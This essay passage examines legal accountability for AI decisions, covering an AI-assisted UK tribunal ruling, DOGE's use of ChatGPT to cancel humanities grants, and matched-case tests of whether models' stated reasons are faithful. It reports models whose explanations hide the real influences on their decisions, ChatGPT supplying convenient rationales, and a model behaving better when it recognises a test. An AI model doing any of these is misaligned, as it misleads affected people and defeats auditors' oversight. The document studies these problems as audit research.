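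Another tax case shows a more careful way to divide the work. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, the UK tribunal judge McNall (2025) disclosed that he had used AI to produce his decision. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* reports that this is apparently the first published UK judicial decision of its kind. McNall described a more limited use than that headline suggests, saying he used AI mainly to summarise the documents, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did no legal research with it and wrote that he weighed the arguments entirely himself.

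The case concerned which documents HMRC had to hand over in eleven appeals, with about £15 million of tax at stake. McNall thought it suitable for AI because he could decide it from the parties' written arguments, without hearing witnesses or judging anyone's honesty. He ordered HMRC to search again for some documents but refused to make it disclose its internal views.

He wrote, "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material." The parties had written the documents that the AI summarised, so they could check his reasons against those documents. For example, he doubted HMRC's search partly because the taxpayers had eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list. If a summary had invented those documents, both sides would have noticed. A dissatisfied party also had 56 days to apply for permission to appeal. Nobody needed to know how the AI had produced its summaries,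 because people could check them against the originals.

An omission would have been harder to catch. A summary can leave out an argument even if every sentence in it is accurate, and the parties could not see how closely McNall had compared the summaries with the documents. He also cited a higher tribunal's principle that it must be clear "from a fair reading of the decision" that the judge exercised independent judgement. That test is becoming weak, since a language model can write a decision that reads as if a judge had weighed every point. McNall's account of how he worked is better evidence than the style of his reasons, and a judge who gave a false account would risk his position.

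### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholars and cultural institutions. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the federal judge McMahon (2026) established how the government had chosen them. The President had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and some other causes. The agency's staff first rated each grant by its connection to these causes. Two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body set up to cut spending, then took over, though neither had any experience of awarding grants or assessing work in the humanities.

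One of them, Justin Fox, looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as unconnected with DEI. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each project and asked whether it related "at all" to DEI. The answer had to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how plastics companies had influenced city building codes, though its explanation mentioned nothing related to diversity. It also answered yes for a plan to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, with the explanation that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

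Fox listed these answers under the heading "DEI Rationale" and sent the list to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, without telling him about ChatGPT. McDonald objected to cancelling projects that had no DEI component but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff then drafted the notices, typed McDonald's signature and sent them. One version told grantees that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and that it was redirecting its funds to further the President's agenda. It did not mention ChatGPT's reason for the particular grant.

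Nobody could properly defend these reasons. McDonald's name was on the notices, but when lawyers showed him some of the rationales under oath, he conceded that they made no sense. Fox had written the question that produced the rationales, but not the rationales themselves. They may also have had little effect on which grants were cancelled. Only about 40 grants from the previous administration survived, and an official at the agency testified that Fox and Cavanaugh were also cancelling projects because they did not fit the new administration's priorities.

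McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated question that the two men wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and had supplied them. If so, it erred by being too accommodating, not out of any interest of its own. She did not test this, and the question's wording alone may explain the answers, since almost any project relates to diversity "at all". Her ruling did not depend on the suspicion or require her to examine ChatGPT's internals, because the lawsuit was about the question Fox asked, what the government did with the answers and who had the power to act on them.

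The government was answerable because a court could demand evidence. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none mentioned ChatGPT. McMahon ordered it to produce the rest, and it produced about 3,700 more. The lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. McMahon relied on the census case for the principle that courts should not have to accept contrived explanations, and she used emails and spreadsheets much as the Supreme Court had used the Secretary's files.

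In May 2026 she ruled for the grantees. She found that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because the government had chosen which grants to end based on their viewpoint. SDNY Blog quotes her as calling this an "expressly ideological method of classification". She also found that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Collins reports for the Associated Press that she said a new administration may pursue its own lawful funding priorities. So the government might have had acceptable reasons for ending some of these grants, but she judged it on the reasons it had acted on.

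She also ruled that DOGE had no legal power to end the grants. Congress had given authority over them to the agency's chairperson, with advice from a council of experts, and a typed signature did not make DOGE's decision the chairperson's. This is the main difference from the tax case, where the judge whose name was on the decision had weighed the arguments himself. The government could not pass responsibility to the software either. International Business Times UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* describes ChatGPT in a heading as the government's "chosen instrument", and people are normally responsible for how they use an instrument they choose.

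She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations and barred it from spending the money on anything else, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government appealed in July 2026, and the case was still open in late August. National associations of scholars and writers had brought the case, and they needed a year of litigation to win. A grantee with no lawyer would have had only the notice, signed in the name of a man who had not made the decision, and could not have found out what Fox had asked ChatGPT.

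## Whether AI should meet a stricter standard than people

According to Premise 4, equally opaque decision-makers deserve equal standards. Existing law does not settle whether this is right. Regulation B sets much the same duty for loan officers and scoring systems, while the GDPR gives people extra rights over fully automated decisions. The best-known defence of equal standards comes from Zerilli and colleagues, who used Dennett's stances to argue that software needs no design-level explanation. Their critics have found real differences between people and AI systems, but these differences may justify closer checks on a system without entitling Parent A to a fuller letter.

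### Stakes and capacities

Zerilli and colleagues argue that the standard of transparency should depend on a decision's stakes, not on who or what makes it. They use "transparency" broadly, to include audits as well as explanations. For low-stakes uses such as ranking web pages, they would require only that the software be certified before anyone buys it, much as an employer might require only a degree. For parole decisions and medical screening, they would add regular checks on how well the person or system performs. A leader who can send an army abroad should meet a higher standard than any person or machine whose decisions matter less.

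In 2018 a UK parliamentary committee called it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues object that officials cannot explain their own thinking that fully either. They fear that the rule could exclude a more accurate system for failing a test that human decision-makers would also fail, and so deprive people of better decisions.

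They accept that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because regulation should then push AI to perform as well as it can. This exception weakens their principle more than they suggest. The stakes of Parent A's claim are the same however good the software is, so the higher standard would have to be justified by what the software can do. If software can be held to a higher standard of accuracy because it is capable of more accuracy than people, it could also be held to a higher standard of transparency if it is capable of more transparency.

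Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had claimed this greater capacity for AI. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues had already pointed out that developers can build a system to store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argued that using algorithms can make it far easier to find out whether someone has discriminated, but that this depends on the law setting appropriate requirements.

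### A fault in the design

Zerilli and colleagues accept that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably practical. The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) build on this point. They argue that the design of software is usually easier to examine than the design of a brain, so we should by default hold software to a stricter standard of transparency.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The Boeing 737 Max 8 had software that adjusted its angle in flight and relied heavily on one sensor. The sensor malfunctioned, and the software pushed the nose down. One explanation is that the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. Günther and Kasirzadeh find that insufficient because it leaves out the decision to rely on one sensor, which the manufacturer has to reconsider to prevent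 another crash. Muralidharan and Savulescu think that goals such as fairness and contestability require help in understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct, rather than access to its inner workings. Such help would not be useful to crash investigators, who need to know why the decision was wrong.

A defender of equal standards could reply that investigators treat people the same way. If a pilot has a stroke at the controls, they look for a medical cause rather than his reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh agree that when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, the disorder explains the swearing better than any intention could. But they point out that we can often give such an explanation for software and only sometimes for a person. Engineers can also change software much more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, which makes them more responsible for what the software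 does.

The municipality can also influence how its caseworkers decide by training them or reducing their workload, and it shares the blame if it overworks them. Still, people who built a faulty tool and can repair it should find out what went wrong. They may be less able to do so for a neural network than the Boeing example suggests. Boeing's engineers chose to rely on one sensor, so someone could find that choice in the plans. The dependence of Parent A's refusal on punctuation would have emerged in training without anyone choosing it, and an engineer could know the network's number of layers and training method without discovering it. Mechanistic interpretability might reveal it, but with much more work than reading the plans.

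### Networks without reasons

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns networks that we cannot explain in terms of beliefs and reasons at all. They imagine a network that looks at 1,200 pixels and judges whether a picture contains a dog. One of the quantities that decides the matter might be:

x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Here x₁ stands for the colour of the first pixel, x₂ for the colour of the second, and so on. Nobody can say what belief this formula corresponds to. Perhaps the network would have found a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but the same change might make no difference to the next picture. Dennett accepts an explanation in terms of beliefs only if it helps predict what the system will do, and this one would not. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a network a proper black box and conclude that we can explain it only by its design.

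But an explanation does not have to mention beliefs. A lender complies with Regulation B by naming the factors its system scored, whether or not the system believes anything about them. A welfare file consists mostly of diagnoses, dates and sentences, which are easier to name than combinations of pixels. Mayne and colleagues found that language models' explanations help predict the models' decisions, although very little for moral dilemmas. A language model is therefore not obviously a proper black box.

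If the municipality did use one, describing its design would not help Parent A either, since a formula like the one above cannot justify a refusal. But a caseworker who could only say that the file felt like a refusal would also breach the duty to give reasons. Under equal standards, neither should decide the claim, so this case does not require a double standard.

### Unfamiliar mistakes

Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that AI systems are opaque in a different way from people, though he does not dispute that they can be as transparent. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and in similar environments, so he considers them stable, fairly uniform and safe. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for different goals. Hill refers to writers such as Nick Bostrom, who fear that an AI might follow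 its instructions in a strange way that destroyed humanity, for example by turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would decide to do that, however poorly we understand the official's brain.

Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, describe a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 in which the driving software apparently mistook another vehicle for part of the sky. They observe that no human driver ought to make that mistake, even though, by their account, Tesla's cars had caused far fewer accidents until then than human drivers would have.

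Hill also expects AI to find new ways of discriminating and of hiding it. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, this could happen because software can infer facts such as age, sex and social status from other data, including what someone buys. Software could therefore use an applicant's race without being given it, whereas people often assume that an official who never learned an applicant's race cannot have used it. Suppose that caseworkers in a district with many immigrants write hurried notes with little punctuation. A model that treated poor punctuation as a sign of a weak claim would then disadvantage immigrants, and nobody would have thought to check for this. To detect such substitutes, developers need to collect the information the system is not supposed to use, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues want the law to allow this only for testing.

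Hill does not measure how uniform human opacity is, and "safe" is a generous word for processes that he agrees will go on making people racist in predictable ways. But predictability has value, because lawyers know from long experience which prejudices to look for in an official.

Hill's argument supports testing more than explanation. He writes that there might be no relevant difference between AI and people if there were just one kind of opaque AI, it developed as slowly as we did, and long observation had shown it to be as predictable as we are. Observers could establish that predictability without understanding how the AI works. On that view, the municipality should keep to one version of its model and try it on many claims before relying on it. Longer letters to applicants would not address Hill's concern, and he warns that plausible explanations could disguise a dangerous process.

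However, testers can only try the situations they think of, and Hill worries about the ones they miss. In an example from Reed and colleagues, developers train a self-driving car to recognise the moose and bears on Canadian roads, but the car then encounters a peacock. They suggest that tools for studying a system's reasoning might help find cases where it would behave unexpectedly. Experts would therefore have a reason to inspect the municipality's model even after it had passed every test they could devise.

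### One model and ten thousand files

Some people think AI should meet a stricter standard than human decision-makers because a single model can repeat a fault across many more cases. If 40 caseworkers each decide 250 claims a year, and one of them lets punctuation determine 2% of her decisions, she treats five families unfairly. If a single model with the same fault decides all 10,000 claims, it treats 200 families unfairly.

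Zerilli and colleagues doubt that the scale of their effects distinguishes machines from people. A supreme court's ruling binds everyone in the country, and some political leaders have even wider influence. They also argue that wider effects just mean higher stakes, which call for more transparency from a person too.

This answer preserves the principle but concedes much of what the critics want. A supreme court publishes its rule with its reasons, and lawyers can criticise the rule before anyone applies it to the next case. A model that penalises poor punctuation applies a rule that nobody has published or even noticed. It has the same effect as a confidential instruction to all 40 caseworkers to refuse claims with untidy notes. An auditor should examine both the model and such an instruction much more closely than one caseworker's letter.

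One family's income depends on Parent A's letter, whether a person or an AI writes it, so scale is no reason to make the letter longer. But 200 families may depend on the municipality's decision to adopt a model or accept an update, so closer scrutiny would do the most good at that stage. Scale also has an advantage, because the municipality could stop the unfairness in all later claims by correcting one model.

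One argument for trusting officials more than a machine is that they often work in committees and under appeal bodies. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a committee may well be more transparent than a single machine, but it is also more transparent than a single person.

### Opening a mind

Günther and Kasirzadeh mention privacy as another possible ground for a double standard but do not develop it. People have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive kinds of transparency, and machines may have no such right. American law already lets people keep some reasons to themselves. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of divorce, which once required proof of wrongdoing such as adultery or desertion. California changed its law in 1969 to let couples divorce without such an explanation, and every other state has since done the same, partly because ideas about privacy and autonomy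 had changed.

A caseworker has a weaker claim to privacy about a refusal she issues at work than a couple has about their marriage. But a brain scan that could reveal why she refused might also reveal other things about her, such as an illness or her political views. That would be a reason not to scan officials even if the method Lorne Semrau relied on became accurate. The same reason would not apply to a model unless it turned out to have interests of its own. Its developer might claim trade secrets, but the CJEU has ruled that a court or authority can examine those in confidence.

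However, the privacy argument only removes an objection to inspecting a model. Someone who wants to inspect it still has to show that the results would justify the inspection.

Jurors are similarly protected from having to explain their decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report two common justifications: jurors might choose popular verdicts over legally correct ones, and challenges to their reasoning would weaken public confidence and slow the courts. They conclude that AI systems don't need this protection because AI systems don't feel social pressure. This addresses only the first justification. If every applicant could dispute a model's internal features in court, those disputes could slow the courts just as much.

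### Two accounts of an accident

People may also demand more from AI because they overestimate the explanations they get from one another. Reed and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, and compare what investigators could say about it with what a human driver would say. The car's software first uses laser data, which it processes faster than sonar, and classes the object in the road as a plastic bag with a probability of 0.82. After adding the sonar data, it classes the object as a person with a probability of 0.91, and brakes too late. The human driver says she took the pedestrian's flapping dark coat for a rubbish bag and braked hard when she realised her mistake.

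The two accounts have the same main elements. The driver sounds sure of hers, but it depends on her memory, while the car's account consists of probabilities supported by recorded data. Reed and colleagues call the certainty of human explanations "a false certainty" and note that a civil court would ask only whether the driver's version was more likely than not to be true. Peters (2024) similarly argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that human scientific researchers can never be certain of the conclusions they draw from data, so it may be too demanding to insist on full transparency before trusting an AI's results.

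These are good reasons not to reject an account of an AI system merely because it is uncertain, but they do not show that we should hold people and machines to the same standard. The car's account is more informative than the driver's. It includes the weights the software gives to sonar (0.6) and laser data (0.4), which an engineer could adjust. A court with access to those records should not ignore them just because no human driver could produce the equivalent. However, the example depends on investigators being able to obtain such an account. Reed and colleagues thought in 2021 that no single tool could provide the explanations the law needs and that people would have to combine the results of several.

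### Opaque or merely strange?

In *The black box problem revisited*, Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) deny that opacity is a genuine problem. They argue that we know how a machine-learning algorithm works because people designed it to look for patterns, even if we cannot say which pattern led to a particular decision. They consider the human mind more opaque, since we have only a rough idea of how it works.

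Brożek and colleagues think AI troubles people for other reasons, one of which is its strangeness. We interpret other people in terms of beliefs and desires without noticing, and this makes their decisions seem clear. We find it hard to see a decision by software that way once we know how the software works. Another reason is unpredictability. People dislike unexpected results, even though they use machine learning partly to find what they would have missed. Brożek and colleagues remark that nobody would question even a needlessly complex algorithm if it only added numbers up to 100 and always gave the expected answer.

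But Parent A wants to know why she was refused, and knowing that the model looks for patterns does not help her if nobody can say which pattern led to the refusal. Brożek and colleagues may be right that we generally understand algorithms better than minds, but a legal explanation requires knowing how a particular decision was reached, and they admit that this knowledge is missing. They also treat unpredictability mainly as a source of unease, but an unexpected refusal may also be wrong, and it would still be wrong if people got used to it.

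They also dismiss the problem of justification, because a system could find its legal grounds after deciding. They propose software in which one part reaches a decision and another searches for a justification. If the search fails, the decision is rejected or revised. This could prevent refusals with no legal basis, but it would not catch Lars or a model that responds to punctuation.

They conclude, more cautiously than they argue, that the law need not require more explainability from AI than from people, "at least when black boxes perform no worse than humans". Accident figures can help to show that self-driving cars meet this condition, although Reed and colleagues warn that a car might have fewer accidents than human drivers but more fatal ones. It is harder to show for claims like Parent A's, because the municipality has no list of correct answers about which illnesses are "serious",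 and a model might agree with caseworkers only because it had learned their biases.

### What each can do better

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that AI systems generally be able to explain a decision wherever the law would require a person to. A lower standard could let officials use software to avoid accountability, while a higher one would make developers pay for explanations that are not legally necessary. Doshi-Velez and colleagues still expect the standards for people and AI systems to differ in some cases, because the two are good at different things.

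A doctor who did not explain a diagnosis at the time can often do so later if a patient sues. An AI system may have no record of its decision unless its designers planned for one, and they need to know in advance which factors people will ask about. If a lawsuit raises the question of age and nobody recorded it, the designers may be unable to find out whether the system used other data as a proxy for age. These weaknesses could justify a looser standard for AI, or a requirement that designers keep suitable records from the start. But a stricter standard could also be justified, because engineers can repeat a system's decision exactly if they have stored everything it depended on, which nobody can do with a doctor's decision.

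This comparison dates from 2017 and fits scoring systems better than language models. A language model can answer a new question about age immediately, so it appears to have the same advantage as the doctor, but the municipality would still need records to check the answer.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also consider the burden of requiring explanations. They would not require a smart toaster to explain why it classified the bread as ready, but they would consider accepting a slightly less accurate loan system if people could then verify that it did not discriminate. If a system makes fewer errors overall without giving explanations, they suggest that it may be enough to monitor whether those errors fall mainly on protected groups.

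### Who would use the information

In some areas the law manages without any explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a person injured by a badly designed product in the United States can obtain compensation without showing how the manufacturer chose the design. A similar rule for welfare software would compensate Parent A for a wrongful refusal whatever had caused it. The grounds for treating AI differently therefore need not all lead to more explanation:

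| Ground for treating AI differently | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Faults in the design | Inspection by experts who can repair the system |
| Networks without reasons | Neither explanation nor inspection, but a ban on using them where the law requires reasons |
| Unfamiliar and unstable behaviour | Mainly testing, with expert inspection for situations that testers might miss |
| One error repeated across many files | Testing and expert inspection before the organisation adopts or updates a model |
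| People's claim to privacy | Neither, although it removes an objection to expert inspection |
| Strangeness | Explanations that help individuals to understand the system |

Only strangeness directly supports giving individuals fuller explanations. Brożek and colleagues infer from it that the law should judge explanations more by whether they produce understanding and trust than by technical criteria. That standard is risky if the explanation is wrong. Premise 4 is therefore fairly sound for the letter she receives, if the letter is true. It is much weaker for experts' checks on the system, where instability and scale can justify demanding more than anyone would ask about a single caseworker.

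The EU's AI Act makes a similar division. Article 13 covers what the provider of a high-risk system must tell the organisation that uses it, while Article 86 covers what that organisation must tell the person affected. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that providers supply a card with each explanation tool that describes what the tool's results mean and where they are unreliable. The municipality could then use the card to write a short explanation for Parent A without sending her the technical details.

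*Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025) sets a more demanding standard, that a system's logic should be understandable to both the officials it advises and the people it affects. But some of what it asks for is simple, such as giving the probability behind a label like "high risk". It cites research in which mock jurors who saw such a label greatly overestimated that probability. If the label meant a 20% chance of reoffending, a judge who was told the figure could avoid that mistake, and nobody would have to examine the software's internals to provide it.

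## Testing an AI's stated reasons

When a municipality tells Parent A that it refused her claim because the child's illness is not serious, someone may need to check whether that was the real reason. Courts check people's reasons against outside evidence, such as the prosecutors' notes in *Foster*. With a language model, a tester can also change one fact in the file and run the model again, which would not work with a caseworker who remembered the first version.

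Doshi-Velez and colleagues think this kind of test can settle some legal questions. If a borrower suspects that race affected a loan decision, someone can rerun the application with only the race changed. A different outcome is evidence that race mattered, and the developer doesn't have to reveal how the system works.

### The matched-case test

Suppose again that two municipalities use different models, and that both sent Parent A the same letter. A tester can examine each model in four steps:

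1. Make 1,000 versions of Parent A's file that differ only in harmless details such as names and dates, so that the result does not depend on one quirk of wording. Run them all and count the refusals.
2. Run the same files again without changing anything, to see how much the number of refusals varies by chance.
3. Change the factor that the letter names. Here the tester replaces the medical evidence with evidence of a plainly serious illness and leaves the rest of each file alone.
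4. Restore the original medical evidence and change a factor that the letter does not name, such as the punctuation in the case notes. Repeat this for other unnamed factors.

For each change, the tester calculates:

change in refusal rate = (refusals after the change − refusals before it) ÷ number of files

The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| What the tester changed | First model: refusals | Change | Second model: refusals | Change |
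|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, first run | 900 | – | 900 | – |
| Nothing, second run | 906 | +0.6 points | 893 | −0.7 points |
| Illness made plainly serious | 120 | −78 points | 870 | −3 points |
| Punctuation corrected | 890 | −1 point | 250 | −65 points |

For the first model, changing the illness gives (120 − 900) ÷ 1,000 = −0.78, so the refusal rate falls by 78 percentage points. Correcting the punctuation changes the rate barely more than running the same files twice. Both results support the letter. The second model refuses almost as often when the child is seriously ill, but grants most of the claims once the punctuation is correct. Its letter gives a false account of why the municipality refused.

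Results can also be mixed. If a serious illness lowered the refusal rate by 78 points and correct punctuation lowered it by 40, the letter would be true but incomplete.

The tester has to change the named factor enough to affect whether the case meets the statutory standard. If she replaced the child's illness with one that was only slightly worse, the model might rightly refuse again because neither illness met that standard. The formula also measures only the net change in refusals, so a result near zero does not mean that few decisions changed. If correct punctuation turned 60 refusals into grants and 60 grants into refusals, the refusal rate would stay the same even though 120 decisions had changed. The tester should therefore also count how many decisions changed in each direction.

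The municipality could use the same runs to tell Parent A what evidence would have changed the outcome, much as the CJEU suggested for credit profiles. It could also test each letter before sending it. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system with such checks that sorts alerts about possible money laundering. When the system named a change in the facts that would reverse its decision, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 41% for a version that only retrieved evidence. A score for how well its explanations adjusted when the researchers removed an important piece of evidence rose from 0.57 to 0.76. About two in five of the named changes still did not reverse the decision, so a municipality could pass claims that fail such a check to a caseworker.

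### Comparing what matters with what the model cites

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to all the main factors in a question at once. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time and cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender. When they swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time and still never mentioned gender.

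In the full method, a second model lists the factors in a question and writes new versions in which one factor is changed or removed. The researchers put each version to the tested model 50 times and calculate two numbers for each factor. The first is the factor's effect on the answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model gives each answer as often as before and grows as the pattern of answers shifts. The second is the share of explanations that present the factor as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all the factors in the question. A score of 1 means the explanations cite factors in proportion to their effects, and a negative score means they tend to cite the less influential ones.

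One medical exam question concerned a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and showed signs of an eating disorder. The model had to choose a long-term treatment. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet included:

| Factor | Effect on the answers | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Her mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Her refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Her vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

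The explanations never mentioned the factor with the largest effect. A doctor who relied on them to check the recommendation would have concentrated on the wrong evidence.

Across 30 such medical questions, the scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With so few questions, these scores are imprecise, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59. All three models are also old now, so the method is more useful to a municipality than the scores.

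A single score can also hide which omissions are serious. On 30 questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, GPT-4o 0.56 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62. But GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out the influence of a social bias, which a court would probably consider worse than leaving out the influence of safety training, as GPT-4o's more often did. One question asked whether a rich or a low-income volunteer at a bake sale was incompetent. Both GPT models almost always declined to choose, and their stated reason was that the question was ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both models frequently chose the volunteer who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered safety training that makes models avoid such judgements, and the explanations left this out.

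### Factors nobody thought to change

The tester of Parent A's file had to suspect that the punctuation mattered before she could test it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) partly automated the choice of what to test. For each of three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), a language model read 30 files and proposed factors that might affect decisions. The researchers then automatically generated matched versions of many more files and ran them through seven models. They looked for factors that shifted the decisions but which the models cited as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

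An ordinary auditor would not check for some of these effects. Two of Google's Gemma models approved loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the tone was formal, which resembles the caseworker's irritation at the tone of Parent A's application. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision.

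But as Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge, their method cannot find a factor that the model proposing factors leaves out. Proposing more factors also makes false positives more likely. If a tester tries 50 factors that have no effect, two or three will probably pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance. The researchers guard against this by dividing the threshold by the number of factors. For 50 factors, this would lower it to 0.1% and make small but real effects harder to confirm.

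Some factors matter only in rare combinations. A file with 30 yes-or-no facts has 435 pairs of facts and over a billion possible combinations of answers. If a model penalised poor punctuation only when the file also mentioned a foreign hospital, a tester whose files mentioned no foreign hospital would never discover the penalty.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that even well-known biases can depend on the setting. They gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in the race or gender suggested by the applicant's name, and instructed the models not to discriminate. In a simple version of the test, race changed the interview rates of four openly available models by about two percentage points at most. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and a description of its culture, one of the models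 chose to interview Black candidates 11 points more often than white ones. An auditor who ran only the simple test would have missed this bias. In a similar test of Claude 4 Sonnet, race or gender changed the decision on 63 résumés, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either.

An account of the model's internal computation could in principle suggest what to change, such as the punctuation, and a matched-case test could then confirm that the change mattered. Current methods sometimes provide such leads, as the 2025 trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition did. But that trace covered a short sum, and a welfare file can run to many pages. The researchers also usually knew roughly what to look for, and the tester here doesn't.

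### Factors that come together

Some factors are hard to change separately. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that to test whether a security system that reads faces treats men and women differently, a tester would need a second face identical except for gender. Written files cause similar problems. In one of the medical questions that Matton and colleagues used, the list of factors included both the patient's symptoms and his reason for seeking help, but both were the same severe chest pain, sweating and nausea, so a tester could not change one without changing the other. Arcuschin and colleagues had a model check their altered files for unintended changes and discarded 42% of the proposed factors as a result.

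In Parent A's case, the number of doctors' letters in the file might be such a factor. Children with serious illnesses usually have more letters, so a model might learn to refuse claims with few letters without giving much weight to their contents. Removing letters to test this would also remove medical evidence. The tester could instead add letters that repeat the same facts, but the model might treat repetition as a sign of a weak claim.

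Karvonen and Marks used the model's internals to deal with a similar problem. They removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Several models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. The models might have inferred race from the college, but they might also have been responding to its prestige or location. Nobody can separate these explanations by changing Howard's racial history while keeping everything else about it the same.

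The researchers therefore used a separate set of artificial cases, in which they knew each person's race, to record the models' average internal activity for Black people and for white people. They treated the difference between the two averages as a scale for race, then moved the activity for every résumé to the midpoint of that scale. For example, if the averages had been 2 and 6, they would have set the activity for every résumé to 4. In this test and another difficult one, the change reduced the bias from as much as 7.6 points to typically below 2.5.

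This is the best evidence so far that mechanistic methods can check a stated reason where outside testing cannot. The scale for race did not come from the colleges, so the models had probably inferred race from the colleges themselves. The evidence is not proof, because the scale might have captured another difference between the two sets of cases, such as social class. The researchers also needed access to the models' internals and had to know in advance to look for race. The change lowered one model's general knowledge score by almost four points.

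### Files that look like tests

A model might also decide differently if a file looks like part of a test, and altered files can look odd. The generator that Arcuschin and colleagues used sometimes produced unlikely applicants, such as a Miguel Garcia who belonged to a Hindu organisation. A model that had learned to recognise such files might decide them more carefully than real claims, and its test results would then be better than its ordinary work.

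Karvonen and Marks found a difference between simple and realistic settings, but this is not evidence that the models recognised a test, since the added details may have affected the decisions in other ways. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on artificial files. The municipality could take real files, change one fact in each and mix them with the day's ordinary claims, making sure that nobody acted on the results for the altered files.

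An internal account could show whether the model had represented a file as a test. Researchers could then suppress that representation and see whether the decision changed. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a similar experiment, in which the model misbehaved more often in some tests for misconduct when researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising tests. Because the tests were for misconduct, the results do not show how a model would treat benefit claims. Suppressing such a pattern can also disturb a model in other ways, so it is hard to be sure that the model then behaves as it would outside a test.

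### Models that have changed

An appeal can take a year, and by then the provider may have replaced the model that refused Parent A. Rerunning her file on the new model, or analyzing that model's internals, would show only how the new model decides. If nobody has kept the old model, neither method can show why it refused her.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that courts sometimes draw conclusions against a party that could have provided missing information, and an appeal body might do the same if the municipality had kept no records of the decision. A municipality that rents its model would need a contract requiring the provider to keep old versions available.

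*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes rules for such changes. Caputo, an American legal scholar, wants government agencies to use more AI, but with new forms of oversight. Agencies would log every change to a system. If a change significantly affected the outcomes, the reasoning or particular groups of people, the agency would have to give notice and explain what it expected to happen. In one of his examples, retraining makes a disability benefits model rely on medical evidence instead of work history. The approval rate might stay the same, but applicants would need to know about the change to send the right evidence.

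To detect a change in reasoning, Caputo suggests running a fixed set of cases through both versions of the model and comparing their internal activity. He reports no experiment that does this. A difference would not necessarily mean that the model's reasons had changed, because retraining could rearrange its internal activity while the same facts continued to determine its decisions. Matched-case tests on both versions would show more directly whether a factor's influence had changed, but only for factors the agency thought to test. The internal comparison would be more useful as a warning that something else might have changed.

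### Audits and the limits of written reasons

Caputo agrees with defenders of the analogy argument that human reasoning is opaque. He cites Nisbett and Wilson and points out that when an examiner denies a disability claim, nobody can verify that her stated reasons match her thinking. In his view, administrative law relies on written reasons and procedures largely because courts could not examine the reasoning itself. Unlike those defenders, he concludes that courts may eventually be able to examine an AI's reasoning, if people can inspect a network in ways that they cannot inspect a brain.

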